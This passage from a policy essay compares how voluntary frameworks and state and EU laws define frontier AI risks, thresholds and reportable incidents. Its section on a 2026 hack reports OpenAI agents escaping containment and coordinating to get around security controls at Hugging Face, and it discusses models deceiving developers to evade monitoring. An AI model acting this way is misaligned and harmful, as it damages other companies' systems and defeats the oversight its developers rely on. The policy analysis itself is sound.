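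How easily developers can defend an agreement also depends on its subject. A common definition of "novice" is easy to justify because it helps customers and leaves each company free to sell what it likes. An agreement to delay certain models until they pass a joint test would be harder to defend, even if the delay prevented serious harm, because it would restrict what customers can buy. Government supervision would give developers more legal certainty, so SAFA's founders may have lost that certainty as well as credibility when the plan for federal oversight stalled.

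### Settling words before tests

A committee could also agree too early on a measure that turns out to be poor, such as Anthropic's DNA screening test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* acknowledges that the science of measuring AI safety is immature, with little scientific consensus.

The rheumatoid arthritis set suggests a way to reduce this risk. It called for every trial to measure pain and disability, but let researchers choose between instruments and replace them as better ones appeared. AI developers could likewise agree, before they agree on a test, that every biology report should state how much a model helps a novice compared with a fixed baseline. Readers would still struggle to compare scores from different tests, but would at least know that the tests were meant to measure the same thing.

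A committee could set an expiry date for each test, after which developers would stop using it unless the committee renewed it. A developer that found a fault before then could publish a replacement alongside the old scores, without waiting for the committee's next meeting. If the replacement were clearly better, other developers could adopt it straight away, and the committee could approve it later.

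## How law takes over, or fails to settle, the definitions

A legislature can make a definition binding on developers, who are free to ignore one written by a committee. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have rules for developers of the most advanced AI models. These rules settle the definitions of a few terms and leave many others to the companies.

Lawmakers began by borrowing from voluntary practice. In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, the California Legislature said that major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of safety frameworks as a best practice. But it also found that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient", and concluded that reporting should be compulsory and standardised. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repeats this finding almost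 word for word. The finding fits the evidence from the frameworks, which share headings but set different thresholds.

SB 53 also gave legal status to the system card, a format that companies had developed on their own. A developer must publish a report with each new frontier model, and a system card that contains the required information meets this requirement.

### One text in three states

In 2026 New York replaced its own definitions with California's. The New York State Senate's first version of the RAISE Act had defined a large developer as one that had spent at least $5 million on computing for one model and at least $100 million in total. The governor criticised that version as not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under the new definitions, a frontier model is one trained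 with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer is a company that trains such models and has annual revenue above $500 million. The two states now also require identical frameworks and share a definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law as the third state law to use "the same core regulatory template". The New York and Illinois laws both take effect in January 2027.

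California's definitions thus spread to two other large states in just over nine months, while developers have mostly not adopted one another's thresholds in three years. Legislatures have less reason than developers to keep their own definitions, because a state loses no customers when outsiders can compare its law with another's, and copying a finished text saves work.

Agreement is weaker beyond these three states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026, found that they agree on the broad outlines but not on key definitions or whom the rules should cover.

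### What the laws define

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter, and AI companies contributed extensively. Developers that don't sign the code must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

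| | California, New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Most serious risk | "Catastrophic risk": a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | "Systemic risk": large-scale effects of the most capable models on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, with no minimum number |
| Reportable incident | "Critical safety incident": one of four kinds of event, three of which require injury, death or catastrophic harm | "Serious incident": death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law |
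| Framework | "Frontier AI framework": documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, which the developer must publish | "Safety and security framework": goes to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Capability thresholds | Set by the developer | Set by the developer |

The American definition of catastrophic risk covers only three kinds of model behavior: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; and evading the control of its developer or user.

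The definition also sets a baseline, which the companies' frameworks do in different ways. It excludes information that people could already find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the category that includes chatbots, so a developer can't dismiss its model's help with a weapon because a rival's chatbot already offers the same help. This baseline is close to Google DeepMind's, which excludes generative AI, and it now applies to every developer covered by the three laws.

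Other parts of the definition are less exact. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the laws don't state how likely a disaster has to be. The minimum number of deaths is as much a political choice as a scientific one. An earlier draft of California's law set it at more than 100, twice the figure in the final law, according to the State Assembly's analysis.

The largest gap in SB 53 is that it defines the disaster but not the abilities that could lead to it. Each large developer decides which abilities those are and describes how it sets and assesses its own thresholds. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that there is no minimum standard for the resulting plan. Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress and OpenAI's for a fivefold increase are therefore both acceptable under the law.

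Lawmakers standardised simpler facts instead. In California, a developer's report on a new model must give its release date, languages, types of output and intended uses. The EU code includes a standard form for details such as licensing, technical specifications and datasets, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A hospital can therefore compare the languages two models support, but still has to work out what each developer means by "Critical".

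SB 53 may even discourage precise definitions. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company commits to a specific testing schedule, a short delay like the three days Anthropic once reported could now break the law, whereas a company that promised only to test "regularly" would probably be safe. The attorney general might never pursue such a small lapse, but a cautious lawyer would still notice that the precise commitment carries more legal risk.

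### One hack under several laws

In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), described hundreds of agents coordinating to get around security controls. Yet California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

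The wording of the law explains how that could happen. A critical safety incident in California is one of the following:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

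Under this definition, a loss of control counts only if someone is hurt, so an escape followed by a hack would not qualify unless it caused an injury. The last category requires no injury, but it depends on judgments that two companies could honestly make differently: whether a company's agents had deceived it or merely found a gap in its security, whether the test had been designed to provoke that behaviour, and whether catastrophe had become materially more likely.

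Suppose a similar hack happens in 2027. In a second version, it also shuts down a hospital's computers and seriously injures a patient.

| Rules | Nobody is hurt | A patient is seriously injured | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not reportable | Reportable | 15 days |
| New York and Illinois | Probably not reportable | Reportable | 72 hours |
| EU code, for companies that signed it | Possibly reportable | Probably reportable | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

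In all three states, a developer must also alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU entries are less certain because it isn't clear how far EU rules cover models a company uses only internally. Where the rules do apply, they define a serious incident more broadly. Under the AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, an incident can count if it leads to harm "directly or indirectly", and property damage doesn't have to reach $1 billion.

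The reporting periods also start at different points. Suppose that on 1 March the hospital's logs give the developer good reason to believe its model caused the injury, and that the developer confirms this on 10 March. New York and Illinois count from a "reasonable belief", so the report is due on 4 March. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so a developer that counted from the confirmation would file by 25 March.

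New York's original bill might have covered the version in which nobody is hurt. According to the National Law Review, its definition of a safety incident included a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, but only if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. Adopting California's wording made the two states' laws more alike, but New York lost a category that fits the Hugging Face hack well. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers it a mistake that the law didn't cover the hack.

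SB 53 doesn't use "critical safety incident" consistently. Its reporting rules count the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury, while its whistleblower protections also count theft that leads to property damage.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD has more precise terms for events like the Hugging Face hack, though they don't oblige anyone to report. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. An agent's escape is a hazard if the agent does no damage, but it becomes an incident if the agent goes on to damage another company's systems.

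These definitions could still influence the law. The EU's draft guidance on serious incidents is meant to align with international work such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The European Commission (2025) notes in the draft that the AI Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident", and that other EU rules use the word in ways suited to their own sectors. A hospital, a bank and an AI developer could therefore each report an "incident" to European authorities and mean something different by the word.

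Developers also want clearer definitions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) warns that vague criteria lead companies to report inconsistently, which makes their reports harder to compare. The Forum recommends concrete thresholds or categories of harm, and wants those who must report to help write them. It would generally leave near misses to voluntary channels, because too many minor reports could hide the serious ones.

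That is a reasonable concern, but near misses are often what authorities most need to hear about before anyone is hurt. The Forum's own channel is also private. Since March 2025, its members have had an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum says this has led to safety improvements. This sharing may lead members to use the same terms, but outsiders would find that hard to check.

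Incident reports to the states will not be public either. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish an anonymised summary each year from January 2027. If one developer reports only injuries and another also reports hidden attempts to avoid monitoring, readers of the summary won't know which company used which interpretation. Officials who receive the reports could notice the difference and issue guidance, so common definitions may come more from the regulator than from companies reading each other's reports.

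### The first year of SB 53

California's SB 53 requires the parts of a safety framework that companies were already most willing to write. METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks covered nine elements, and the law requires large developers to address the five that were most common or tied for most common: safeguards, oversight, updates, security for model weights, and capability thresholds. It does not explicitly require conditions for halting release or development, a schedule for evaluations, or tests that draw out a model's full ability.

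*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting such laws into practice, explains the reasoning behind this approach. Companies hold much of the technical knowledge, so SB 53 lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies gain some power to check. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after he vetoed a stricter bill. More than a year after SB 53 passed, Singer and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be and how to handle incident reports. They also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

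The companies' documents from 2026 show little sign that the law has produced common thresholds. Anthropic's weapons category now matches OpenAI's more closely, but OpenAI had narrowed its category before SB 53 existed, and the two companies' baselines and speed limits still differ. OpenAI also wrote a second framework to meet legal requirements, so readers now have to reconcile two documents.

A year is a short time, and the law may have had effects that don't show up in these few comparisons. A researcher could test this by repeating METR's comparison, with the December 2025 edition as the baseline because it appeared just before SB 53 took effect. Shared headings would need to be counted separately from shared thresholds, because the law practically guarantees that the headings will become more alike.

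SB 53 also makes it easier to find out why a definition changed. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a company adopted a rival's threshold, its justification might show whether it was following the rival, a regulator or new test results. Companies could give vague reasons, but the law prohibits materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

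The laws that start in 2027 may have more effect on the content of frameworks. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, and its new oversight office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version before final passage, also requires summaries in a machine-readable format and yearly outside audits from 2028. An auditor that examines several developers will need a consistent way to judge whether each has "substantially complied". That could lead to common criteria, although the auditor checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework, not whether its thresholds match a competitor's.

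### How EU rules reach voluntary reports

Legal requirements can also shape voluntary reports. In June 2026 the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) produced a crosswalk that matches version 2.0 of the HAIP questionnaire to the requirements of the EU's AI Act and code. According to the OECD, 80% of the questions refer to matters that EU rules cover, and 58% of those questions align strongly or partly with them.

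The two percentages apply to different totals. If the questionnaire had 50 questions, 40 would have a counterpart in EU rules, and about 23 of those 40, or 46% of the whole questionnaire, would align strongly or partly. The published figure doesn't separate strong matches from partial ones.

The overlap still saves work, because a company can reuse evidence it prepared for the EU when it answers the HAIP questions. This reuse may also let readers outside the EU's institutions see some of that evidence, since HAIP reports are public, while developers give their full EU documents mainly to regulators.

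But this makes it harder to tell what voluntary reporting achieves. If two companies paste the same EU terms into their HAIP reports, the reports will look more alike even if neither company has read the other's. Researchers who compare the next round of reports should therefore separate companies that signed the EU code from those that didn't. The crosswalk matches questions rather than answers, so it can't show whether companies' thresholds agree.

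### One report for three sets of rules

In a guide written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney and colleagues propose a more detailed common reporting format covering only the models that developers use inside their own companies. These models can be more capable than any on sale. Anthropic, for example, had been using Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks when it announced the model in April 2026. California, New York and the EU all address internal use but leave developers wide discretion over what to report.

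The proposed report would suit all three sets of rules. It would cover the means, motive and opportunity for two dangers, AI systems misbehaving on their own and employees misusing them. For a misbehaving model, evidence of means includes scores on research and programming tests. Evidence of motive includes tests that tempt the model to break rules and records of actual misbehaviour. Opportunity depends on what the model may access and how the company monitors it. For employees, the report would include information on security vetting and how many people have each level of access.

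Many of these indicators come from risk reports that Anthropic and other developers had already published. Voluntary reporting has therefore supplied material for a template that could help companies meet legal duties, much as medical committees chose common outcomes from lists drawn from published trials. But the template mostly standardises the subjects companies report on rather than the tests they use.

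The state laws call for summaries of internal risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule, so a model could go from first internal use to public announcement between two reports. Delaney and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model. They also recommend keeping most information about employees in a confidential annex, because a malicious insider could use it to find weak defences.

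Other developers can't learn from reports that only regulators see. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that companies publish edited versions of the reports they already prepare for the states. It notes that METR has assessed the risks of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the most capable ones. A single assessor can ask all four companies the same questions, which may make their risks easier to compare than four separate reports under the same headings would.

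### Whether to define danger now

Some people want governments to go further and define dangerous levels of AI ability themselves. One way would be a common hazard scale. One level might mean that a model gives a novice substantially more help with a known weapon than the tools available in 2021 did. Developers could keep their own names and tests but would have to report where each model falls on the scale.

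The case for government action now rests partly on the fact that companies have agreed on little by themselves. Newsweek reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that governments will have to set legal limits next year on how far developers can safely go. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency and slow standard-setting may not protect the public from sudden dangers, and that federal experts need legal authority to respond. Officials could use that authority more predictably if they and the developers had already agreed on what counts as dangerous.

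The opposing argument is that lawmakers would lock in measures that are still immature. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues also warn that responding too early can entrench ineffective policies, but that waiting can leave society exposed.

The American definition of a frontier model depends on training compute, so it can become outdated as training methods improve. Suppose a certain level of ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train this year, and better methods cut that to a quarter next year. An equally capable model would then need only 5 × 10²⁵ operations and would fall outside the definition.

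California's lawmakers anticipated this problem for only some terms. The state's technology department must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The final bill dropped a provision that would have let the attorney general make rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The required review doesn't cover "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", the term that the Hugging Face hack tested.

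Even after a law passes, definitions can remain unsettled for years. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, companies still had no settled definition of which incidents they must report. It argues that without such a definition, nobody can tell whether a reporting rule is enforceable.

The risk of freezing immature measures is a strong reason not to write particular tests or scores into a statute. It is a weaker objection to a scale that describes levels of ability in words, especially if an agency can revise it. New York's office seems better placed than California's to try such a scale, because it can make rules without waiting for a new law. Each developer would still judge its own model's level, so the agency would need the access and expertise to challenge those judgments.

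Congress could also interrupt the states' work. A bipartisan discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek. Its sponsors have not introduced it. If Congress passed it as written, the definitions that three states now share could lose much of their legal force soon after New York and Illinois began to apply them.
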